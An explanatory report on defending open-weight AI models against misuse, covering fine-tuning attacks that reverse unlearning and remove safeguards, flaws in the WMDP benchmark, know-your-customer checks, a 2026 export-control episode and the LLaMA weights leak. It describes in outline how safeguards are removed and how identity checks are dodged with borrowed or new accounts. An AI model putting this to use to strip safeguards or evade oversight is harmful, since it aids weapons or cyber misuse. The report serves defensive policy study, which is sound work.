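# Identity checks, unlearning and implanted false facts as defences against misuse of open-weight AI models

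## What publishing a model's weights changes, and how a defence is tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.AI, among others, publish such models. Other developers keep their strongest models on their own servers, which users can reach only through a website or a programming interface (API). Open release allows independent research and lets firms use a model without handing their data to a third party. It also permanently ends the developer's control over the model. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack can run a private copy unobserved, and can train it further until its built-in restrictions stop working.

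Researchers have proposed defences against such misuse that either control access to a model or change the model itself. With know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the provider verifies who a user is, and often what they want the model for, before and during use. Unlearning changes the model's weights so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, such as advanced virology. Implanting false facts means training the model further on invented documents so that it treats wrong claims about a hazardous subject as true, and anyone who extracts an answer gets a useless one.

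### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it uses numbers called weights, or parameters, to compute how likely each possible token is to come next. Whatever the model has learned from its training text is stored in these weights. Removing knowledge is a research problem because there is no separate list of facts from which a developer could delete an entry.

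Training sets a model's weights. At each step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Training a small model of 6.9 billion weights took about 131,000 steps, 550 billion tokens and five days on 128 specialised processors in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford.

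Fine-tuning continues the same process from the finished weights, on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a hospital might use it to adapt a model to clinical notes. It takes much less computing than pretraining. The fine-tuning attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran against their own models used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining, and took 17 hours on two processors. An attacker therefore needs far fewer resources than the developer, who has already done the pretraining and published the weights.

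### What a developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer controls. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse, ask users for identification and close the accounts of those who break the rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such measures give no reliable assurance once the weights are public. A content filter is a separate program that runs next to the model, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Nobody holds a central log of requests, and there is no account to suspend because a downloaded copy works without the developer's permission.

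A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to recall the model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Taking a model off a hosting site slows its spread but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

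*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that repairs have a similar limit, because a corrected version helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, so a company that publishes open-weight models itself acknowledges this limit.

Publishing a model's weights affects unlearning and false facts most by letting users change those weights. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

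The difference between open and closed models is one of degree. Users get round closed models' safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and some providers sell fine-tuning through an API, as NTIA notes. The largest open models are also expensive to run. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. These requirements hinder amateurs much more than states or well-funded groups.

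How much all this matters depends on how close open models come to the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

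These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Even if the gap were eight months rather than four, a dangerous capability that first appeared in a closed model would appear within a year in an open model that nobody can withdraw.

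### Where the three defences stand among the others

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts the available measures into three groups. Model-based measures are built into the weights, so a user cannot easily separate them from the model. Scaffolding-based measures, such as content filters and watermarks on the output, run alongside the model. A user can trivially switch them off, but they still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Procedural measures are steps the developer takes around a release: audits, documentation, releasing in stages, withdrawing a model from download, or deciding not to publish it.

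Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are a procedural measure that AISI describes as a way to gather information on users, monitor how they use a system and grant access selectively. The checks work only if someone controls access, so they suit a closed model, or the early stages of a staged release, far better than weights that circulate freely. Casper and colleagues class KYC checks as non-technical and leave them out of their survey.

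Unlearning is a model-based measure, one of the fine-tuning techniques that suppress harmful capabilities. AISI reports that a few dozen training examples can undo the current techniques within minutes. It lists teaching a model incorrect information about harmful topics as an open problem in training data curation, not as an established measure. Casper and colleagues also consider this approach unresolved, and are unsure whether the false beliefs generalise robustly and what else in the model they disrupt.

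AISI favours two other measures most. The first is pretraining data filtering, which removes texts on a hazardous subject before the model is first trained. The second is an audit in which testers have full access to the model and can fine-tune it. AISI describes its ratings as the best guesses of technical staff. Its researchers also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, the main study in favour of filtering, so AISI's preference for filtering is not independent confirmation of that study.

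### Resistance as a quantity

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, and that a practical defence can at best make the work onerous. The claim that a defence "survives fine-tuning" is therefore incomplete without a figure for the attack budget at which it fails, meaning the steps, tokens, data, computing time and money needed to restore the harmful capability. A model's tamper resistance is high when that budget is large.

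The number of steps in a fine-tuning run is not a reliable measure of its size, because the number of examples per step varies. O'Brien and colleagues compiled the largest fine-tuning runs from ten earlier studies that tried to elicit hazardous biology from language models. Those runs ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and the team's own went to 10,000. But the 3,000-step run used one example per step, while a 500-step run in another study used up to 128, and so may have trained the model on about twenty times as many examples.

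The figures also record how long the testers kept going, not when the defence broke. Some ran their attack well past the point of success. When a defence holds to the end of the run, that attack would have to run longer to break it, but another attack might break it sooner. O'Brien and colleagues concede this about their own tests and think it likely that different attacks would get more out of their models.

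How well a defence performs in testing depends partly on who attacks it. Papers that propose a defence often report that it resists training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues know of no defence added after pretraining that has withstood more than several hundred training steps when a second party tried to break it. An inventor's own figure therefore deserves less weight than one from outsiders trying to break the defence, though even passing an outside test doesn't guarantee that a defence will hold.

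All of these attacks cost little to run. Casper and colleagues estimate that one of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues, whose own attacks took hours, agree that requiring more steps is a weak barrier, because anyone able to run a hundred almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They hope that the need for good data will be a stronger one. The training texts and test questions of WMDP, a public benchmark on hazardous subjects, cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that good material for an attack could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Nobody has established how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it does, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether data is a meaningful bottleneck. If data is not a bottleneck, a defence that holds for ten thousand steps delays a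 determined attacker by less than a day.

The purpose of the fine-tuning also matters. Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to restore or add a harmful capability, and usually relies on text about the hazardous subject. Benign fine-tuning serves an ordinary purpose, such as adapting a model to a company's documents, but may weaken or remove a safeguard without anyone noticing. If everyday text is enough to undo a defence, an attacker doesn't need specialised data. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this by repeating their attack with ordinary Wikipedia articles in place of biology papers.

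### Recovering knowledge and teaching it

A model that answers hazardous questions after fine-tuning may have regained access to knowledge that was in its weights all along, or it may have learned something new from the attacker's texts. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023, in a passage that opens O'Brien and colleagues' paper, that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. In their account, it typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top that makes a capability seem lost, and a small amount of further training on a relevant task revives it.

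If a defence leaves the knowledge in the model and only suppresses it, an attacker can easily recover it. A few training examples may be enough, and they need not contain the facts the attacker wants. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to find it, turn it into training data and train the model at some length. The attacker also needs to know enough to tell good material from bad, and the model will gain only what the data contains and what it can infer from it. The two cases overlap somewhat, because a model that retains general biology can learn the specialised part more easily.

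Many tests cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with the biology forget set of WMDP, 24,453 documents that represent the content to be removed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, took those documents from the research papers on which their test questions were based. A model that scores better after reading them may have recovered what it once held, or it may have learned the answers from the documents.

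Testers can check whether a model still holds removed knowledge, rather than learning it again during fine-tuning, by training it on text that does not contain the answers. They can fine-tune it on some of the removed facts and then question it only about others. Benign fine-tuning provides a similar test. General encyclopaedia articles teach little about laboratory virology, so if a model's virology score rises after training on them, the knowledge was most likely still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues saw this happen in models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, but not in models whose pretraining data they had filtered.

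### WMDP and what a score means

Nearly all of this research needs a way to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. The usual choice is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, and another version has 4,157. Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing yields 25%.

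The questions test proxies for dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues asked specialists to write questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of what an attacker would need. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that its advisers considered sensitive. The team kept the 122 removed biology questions private and used them as a check. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, but it is limited because both sets came from the same writing process and may share its flaws.

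O'Brien and colleagues found flaws in the biology part of the test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, with no knowledge of biology. When they gave three language models the answer choices without the questions, the models were still right between 50% and 55% of the time. All three models got the same 405 questions right, close to a third of the total. They removed those questions, leaving a subset of 868 that is harder to answer with such shortcuts.

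Their second remedy does away with the choices. The tester computes how probable the model finds each of the four answers separately, corrects for length, and takes the most probable one as the model's reply, so the model never gets to compare the options side by side. This does not work for questions such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. After O'Brien and colleagues had dropped 197 of them, 1,076 remained. The same model can look very different from one version to the next:

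| Model | All biology questions | The 405 guessable questions | 868-question subset | 1,076 questions without choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 86.67% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

Llama 3.1's score falls 26 points from the first column to the last. Gemma scores eight points higher than the unfiltered model on the full set, but the two are level when the answer choices are removed, so part of Gemma's apparent advantage in biology was probably skill at taking tests.

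This also makes low scores harder to interpret. A model that lacks specialised biology knowledge but is reasonably good at multiple-choice questions should score well above 25% on the full set. The most strictly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 39.91% on the full set and 34.68% on the 868-question subset, although the filtered models scored at about chance level without answer choices. A defence that lowers a model's score to 25% on the full set has probably disrupted how the model answers such questions, in addition to removing any facts, and that disruption may be easier to reverse than a lack of knowledge.

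Even a flawless version of WMDP would measure only knowledge, which is not enough to establish how much harm a model could help cause. Li and colleagues claim only that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. They add that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. O'Brien and colleagues note that real assistance may also depend on reading images and operating software tools, which a multiple-choice test does not measure. A low score does not prove that a model is safe either, since a model that lacks a fact can often use it when a user pastes in the document that contains it. How much this adds to the risk is debatable, because a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model.

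Risk also depends on conditions outside the model. Tse and colleagues estimate it from the model's capability, where people deploy it, who might want to misuse it, and how well society can absorb or block an attack. One way to block an attack, which Li and colleagues mention, is to screen all orders for synthetic DNA. Where suppliers do this, a model with the same WMDP score is less useful to a would-be attacker.

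## How identity checks on AI users work

An AI company can check who uses its models, just as firms that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers as well as their orders. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks are modelled on those used in banking.

### The banking model and its record

Banks must verify the identity of every new client and assess how trustworthy the client is. They then keep the records current and watch for suspicious transactions, according to *KYChain* (2020), a paper on how banks could share such records securely. Banks also compare names with government lists of sanctioned people and organisations, refuse anyone listed, and more closely examine customers who seem risky. When monitoring finds an unusual pattern of payments, staff review it and report suspicious activity to the authorities. A flagged payment can still go ahead if the review finds a legitimate reason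 for it.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that identity checks and monitoring must be used together. An initial identity check cannot detect a customer who later begins to misuse an account, and monitoring without verified names cannot establish who was responsible.

It is hard to establish how much crime the rules prevent. The US Bank Secrecy Act makes banks report every cash transaction above $10,000, along with the customer's name, address and passport or driving licence number. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that argued against broad KYC rules for AI in November 2026, puts the cost of complying with this regime at $59 billion in a single year. Banks filed 28 million reports on their customers, which led to 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, or about one for every 100,000 reports.

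These figures come from an opponent of the rules and count only one agency's investigations. They also don't measure how many criminals stayed away from banks because of the checks. But Congress has had doubts too. In 1994 it told the Treasury to cut reports on cash by at least 30%, and in 2001 it found that their volume was again interfering with law enforcement. Feldman and colleagues write that monitoring and reporting increase the detection and disruption of illicit finance, but they support this with guidance from the FATF, the body that sets the international standards, rather than with measurements. The cost of the banking rules is therefore better documented than their benefit, so proposals to copy them for AI rest more on the reasoning behind the rules than on evidence that they work.

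### Know Your Scientist

Feldman and colleagues apply the banking model to biological design tools, AI systems that predict the structure of proteins or design new ones. They start from the problem that nobody can reliably tell from a sequence whether it is dangerous. Users can get around keyword filters, and comparison with known pathogens misses designs that resemble none of them. Feldman and colleagues therefore want the host, meaning whoever runs the tool, to ask whether it can trust the user. Others had already suggested KYC for AI, including Egan and Heim, whose *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) sets out a version for firms that rent out computing power. Feldman and colleagues develop the idea for biology in three tiers.

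In the first tier, researchers apply for access through the university, government laboratory, hospital or company where they work. The institution checks their identity and role, whether the proposed use is legitimate, and whether they are on a government exclusion list, such as the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons. The host decides which institutions it trusts. It might look for a biosafety committee or a good compliance record, and it would demand more for a model that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model. Institutions can sponsor outsiders, such as visiting scholars or independent researchers, but must vet and oversee them.

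In the second tier, the host screens the model's outputs by comparing them with known pathogens and hazardous functions. These are the same imperfect tools that the paper criticises, but here a match only has to prompt a question. Suppose a researcher developing an influenza vaccine generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the declared purpose, and the work continues. If someone who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes produced similar sequences, the mismatch would lead to a more serious review.

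The third tier monitors each user over time. When repeated flags, unusual access patterns, or work that doesn't match the stated research goals add up past a threshold, a person, not the software, decides whether to suspend or revoke access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users can lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share their lists of banned users, so that someone banned from one tool could not move to another.

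This division of labour has a precedent in the Federal Select Agent Program, which governs US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Federal law determines which agents the programme covers and who is barred from access to them. The Justice Department carries out security risk assessments of individuals, and the laboratories control day-to-day access.

Feldman and colleagues report no trial of their scheme, and they leave review times, appeals and the exact criteria for trusting an institution to each host. The second tier would miss a novel design that resembled no known pathogen, which would also weaken the third tier because it relies partly on flags from the second. Against a skilled user, much of the protection would come from the institution's original judgement of the applicant.

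Carter takes a similar approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) after interviews with more than 20 experts. Her framework rates each tool by risk and sets stricter access for higher-risk tools. It also sets criteria for legitimate users and describes how to verify that users meet them. She emphasises fairness more than Feldman and colleagues do, and says platforms should apply transparent, defensible and consistent criteria. She also recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who host their models under managed access, which would give small academic groups a practical alternative to publishing the weights.

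Carter also argues that managed access protects a tool's other safeguards, because users have less opportunity to avoid or remove them. Feldman and colleagues accept that their framework does not work for open-weight models.

### What AI companies check now

The large AI companies mostly verify people directly instead of asking an institution to vouch for them. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI has for some time used the identity-checking firm Persona to compare new sign-ups with more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. In April 2025, OpenAI began to require identity documents from organisations that wanted to use its advanced models through the API. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open many accounts under different names. Some ordinary ChatGPT users started seeing requests for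 an ID and a live selfie in June 2026.

Anthropic announced its own checks that month, to take effect on 8 July. Its help page *Identity verification on Claude* describes the procedure. The user photographs a physical government ID and may also have to take a live selfie, which Persona compares with the ID. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not photocopies, digital IDs or student cards. The process usually takes less than five minutes.

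It is less clear who has to verify their identity. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes no general rule but reports a company spokesperson's statement that the requirement applies to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned. The help page is broader and also mentions access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. In either case, the procedure establishes a user's identity but not their intentions, so it covers only the first step of the banking model.

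Both companies ask for more before they unlock advanced cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could show that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Organisations must identify themselves and describe their professional use. OpenAI says on the application form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse and that they add to its existing safeguards.

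Anthropic expanded a comparable scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, on 6 October 2026. The newsletter *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) describes three tiers for organisations whose security work the ordinary models would block. Anthropic verifies every applicant, keeps data on their use to watch for abuse, and reviews top-tier applications with the US government. These programmes are closer to the banking model than a selfie check is, because they combine identity, declared purpose and continued monitoring.

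### The June 2026 order on foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 has powerful cybersecurity abilities. Fable 5 is built on Mythos 5 and has safeguards meant to keep users from reaching those abilities, but officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order applied worldwide and to foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic employees.

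The order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and late that evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives only one reason, that this was necessary to ensure compliance. It calls the technique narrow and says that a demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Anthropic also announced that it was not technically feasible to block only foreign users at short notice. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* goes further, saying that Anthropic had no way of checking its users' nationality.

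Export law had given AI companies little reason to collect this information. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown considers the order a break with that position. Anthropic's identity checks were still almost four weeks away, and Fable 5 was part of a service with hundreds of millions of users.

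Even a passport check would not have settled every case. The order's definition of "foreign" excludes lawful residents of the US, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Whether someone with a French passport could use the models might therefore depend on their residence status. Checks are also harder when a company buys access for its staff, since the AI company may know the firm but not the people who type the prompts. One customer that sued over the order was an American firm with employees in Canada.

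Two weeks later, a second letter from the government exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials no longer had to establish every user's nationality because they had approved the users' employers, an approach that resembles the first tier of *Know Your Scientist*. Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US institutions, as the National Law Review reported later that month.

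The episode shows that a company cannot verify the nationality of a mass-market user base within hours, but it gives little evidence about checks that a company phases in over months. Even a perfect nationality check would not have removed the danger that prompted the order, because an American could have used the same technique to get past Fable's safeguards.

### Privacy and stolen data

Identity checks create records that someone could steal. Anthropic responds to this risk by leaving identity documents with Persona. It can look at them when it reviews an appeal, for example, but doesn't copy them or use them to train models. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who users are, although the same page allows Persona to use it to improve its fraud prevention. SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's retention policies and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in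 both Persona and Anthropic.

Cato is more concerned about the records that monitoring produces. If an AI company has to keep descriptions of its customers' security work, those files could reveal which firms are examining which systems and where the unpatched weaknesses are. A hacker or a dishonest employee could steal the files and use them as a list of targets. Cato also expects journalists and researchers to stop asking legitimate questions about how attacks work once they know a government might read their questions.

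A company can reduce this risk by keeping less data for less time. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, while the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to keep records for five years. But the third tier of *Know Your Scientist* looks for patterns that emerge gradually, and short retention would make the slowest of these harder to detect. *KYChain* proposes a system in which users control who sees their identity records, which could spare them from handing the same documents to every provider. It would not keep the logs private from whoever monitors the use of a model, since they have to be able to see that use.

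### Exclusion of legitimate users

Several Russian citizens said on social media in October 2026 that Anthropic had blocked their accounts right after they verified their identity with a passport. One of them lives on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available, according to The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*. Another apparently lived in Russia, where Claude is not officially available, and appealed without success. The reasons for the blocks remain unclear. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions others who passed with a Russian driving licence, so Anthropic does not seem to reject all Russian documents.

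OpenAI's cyber programme has drawn similar complaints. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on the company's user forum, an applicant describes being rejected despite passing Persona's identity check. Support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. Rejected applicants keep ordinary access, so rejection does less harm than a ban, but security researchers may need the capabilities that remain locked.

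Feldman and colleagues answer this objection partly through sponsorship, which gives independent researchers a way to get access. They also argue that people outside research institutions have little reason to use the most powerful biological design tools, because a design has practical value only after laboratory testing. That argument is reasonable for genome design but does not apply to cybersecurity, where a competent person can do useful work alone with a laptop. Carter's requirement for transparent and consistent criteria addresses the complaints about unexplained refusals more directly, but clear criteria help users only if someone can correct a wrong decision.

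### False and borrowed identities

A person can try to avoid a check by using someone else's documents or account, but Anthropic and OpenAI have made this harder. Anthropic requires the physical document, so a stolen scan is not enough, and a live selfie helps to show that the document's owner is present. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, since 1 September 2026 individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in. The programme's terms also require customers to cover third-party claims arising from misuse of their credentials, with no cap, which gives them a financial reason to guard those credentials.

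These checks do not stop someone who willingly lends an account, or an organisation that exists only to obtain access. Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme would not fully stop a well-resourced state that set up a front institution. They note that banks have found ways to detect customers who hide behind complicated ownership structures, but an AI company would need similar expertise and records.

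People can also avoid a check by staying below the threshold that triggers it. Because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits into smaller sums, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Cato expects AI users to do the same by spreading a task over several accounts or providers, or to move to a model on their own hardware. Blocks can be even easier to avoid. In Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль*, the founder of a Russian company said that an employee who lost access to Claude registered a new account and carried on. The shared exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues propose would help only if the new account's owner was verified and could be identified from the lists.

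### Verified users who turn malicious

Someone may pass every check honestly and misuse the model later. Feldman and colleagues rely on the third tier in this case, but acknowledge that a careful insider who proceeds slowly will be hard to detect, and that no access control fully solves the problem. They also rely on deterrence, because a verified user knows that the host can trace what they do, and risks losing access, their reputation and possibly their job. This should deter a salaried scientist more than someone willing to be caught.

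Cato gives the example of two people who enter the same prompt, a request to map a network's exposed services. One is testing the defences of a rural hospital system and the other belongs to a ransomware gang, and a provider cannot tell them apart from the text alone. Cato concludes that honest firms will disclose their purpose and criminals will lie about it, so the checks will do more to reward honest users than to expose criminals. But the example also shows why a provider might want to know who is asking. It is stronger evidence against relying on self-declared purposes than against a scheme in which the hospital itself has to confirm that the tester works for it.

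### How broad the checks should be

Cato objects largely to how broad the rules could be. It argues that a rule covering all "cyber-related activity" would include routine software patching as well as real attacks, and that companies facing penalties for missing a risky customer would flag every borderline case. It also argues that large AI companies could handle the paperwork more easily than start-ups. Cato would first try heavier penalties for computer crime, better-funded investigators and stronger everyday security, because it thinks governments have not tested these measures rigorously enough to justify going further.

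It makes an exception for small groups of partners who get early access to the most capable systems, because it is sensible to know exactly who they are. Feldman and colleagues are closer to this position than their enthusiasm for KYC suggests, since they distinguish specialised biological tools from general-purpose chatbots that many people have good reason to use. Both arguments support identity checks on a limited number of people who want access to a particular hazardous capability. The evidence for checking every chatbot user's identity is much weaker, and the banking figures give some idea of what this could cost.

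## What identity checks can do once weights can be downloaded

Every check described so far happens on a server that somebody controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights can still ask for a name before sending the file, but the file contains only the model's parameters and the settings needed to load them, so nothing in it limits who can use it. If an approved biologist gives a copy to a stranger, the stranger's copy will work just as well.

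Fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, because unlearning changes the weights and further training changes them again. Fine-tuning does not defeat an identity check at download, which leaves the weights unchanged and stops applying once someone has the file, whether or not they train the model further. The check's value depends on how many people get a copy without passing it, and on whether those people later need services from a company that runs its own check. Tse and colleagues expect KYC checks and monitoring to become a job for the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them.

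Some researchers are trying to attach a check to the model file. The developer would encrypt the weights, and the processor would run or modify the model only after an authorised decryption step. Tse and colleagues consider this promising in concept, but nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of a frontier model. The model would also no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, since not everyone who downloaded it could run it. Other researchers watermark the weights so that copies remain recognisable after modification. A developer could then give each recipient a differently marked copy and trace a leak. However, people can remove the marks with some effort, and tracing a leak does not recover the leaked copies.

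### Where a check is still possible

A developer can still check the identities of people who use a model through its own platform. From 16 July 2026, the large model Kimi K3 was available only through the platform of its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which could ask users for any identification it wanted. Later that month, Moonshot published the 1.56 terabytes of weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone with enough computing power can now download and run K3 without dealing with Moonshot, as Webster and Xu report in *Kimi's Tightrope*.

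Moonshot could have made people apply before downloading K3's weights, and Hugging Face could have asked them for identification. Most people who want to use K3 will never download it, because they don't have the hardware to run it. They pay a company to run it for them, and that company has their account and payment details and can read their prompts. Someone who wants a private copy but owns too few chips can rent them from a cloud provider, which at least knows who is paying.

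| Place | Who can check | Whom the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application to download | The developer | Anyone who gets a copy from an approved recipient |
| Model-hosting site | The site's operator | Users of other sites and file-sharing networks |
| Service that runs the model | The company selling the service | People who run their own copy |
| Rented chips | The cloud provider | People who own enough hardware |

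Someone who gets the file from a friend and runs it on their own machines avoids all of these checks. Few people have the machines to run a model as large as K3, but those who do can help many others. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then download and run. A check that stops 99% of would-be attackers from fine-tuning a model may therefore prevent much less than 99% of the misuse.

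### Gated downloads and the LLaMA leak

Hugging Face lets developers gate a model, so that users have to log in, share their username and email address with the developer, and accept any terms before they can download the files. The developer can add questions, for example about the user's employer or intended use, and can approve requests by hand or let the site approve them automatically. Automatic approval gives the developer users' email addresses but doesn't verify their identities. Manual review can be much stricter, but the developer has to verify what applicants write.

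Meta used an allow-list of this kind for Llama 2 in July 2023. Applicants entered their name, country and organisation on Meta's website and accepted the licence, then requested access on Hugging Face with the same email address. Hugging Face opened the files to accounts that Meta had approved. The licence allowed recipients to pass the model on under the same terms, and copies that required no approval soon appeared on Hugging Face. The allow-list recorded who had accepted the licence from Meta but did little to limit who could get the model.

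Meta had been more selective with the first LLaMA models, which it announced in February 2023. It reviewed researchers' applications case by case and gave the weights to those it approved, under a non-commercial licence. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and people began to share them over BitTorrent. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Once a single copy had leaked, screening applicants could no longer limit who had the model, even if everyone Meta approved was a genuine researcher.

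A simple calculation shows why this is likely to happen again. If a developer gives the weights to *n* recipients, and each independently leaks them with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 5% with 50 recipients, about 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. Keeping the overall risk at 5% with 1,000 recipients would require *p* to be only about 1 in 19,500.

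The formula assumes that the recipients' leaks are independent, but some recipients work in the same laboratory or store their copies on the same badly secured server. Their leaks would tend to happen together, which makes the chance of at least one leak lower than 63% for the same average risk. The 0.1% figure is also only an illustration. A recipient may be an organisation where dozens of people can copy the file, and the risk grows the longer it keeps the file. Still, the calculation supports limiting early access to a few dozen partners, since even careful vetting cannot make a group of thousands safe.

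### Hosting sites and companies that run models

A hosting site can also remove a model. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks this gives governments more power than people assume. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that bad actors would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. This is true of the easiest routes, but people shared LLaMA over BitTorrent without needing a hosting platform or a cloud provider.

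Identity checks can also miss people who use modified versions of a model. Tse and colleagues report that when users upload a modified version, the original's restrictions on use do not reliably carry over. A site that checks everyone who downloads the original would therefore have to find the modified versions and check their users too.

Companies that run open models for customers are in a better position, because they can do nearly everything the provider of a closed model can. A large amount of use goes through such companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to different models, 60% of the tokens requested from the US in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A congressional report discussed in the article warns that such figures could drastically understate how common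 Chinese models are. Firms that run a model on their own machines do not appear in OpenRouter's billing records, and nobody outside those firms can check their users.

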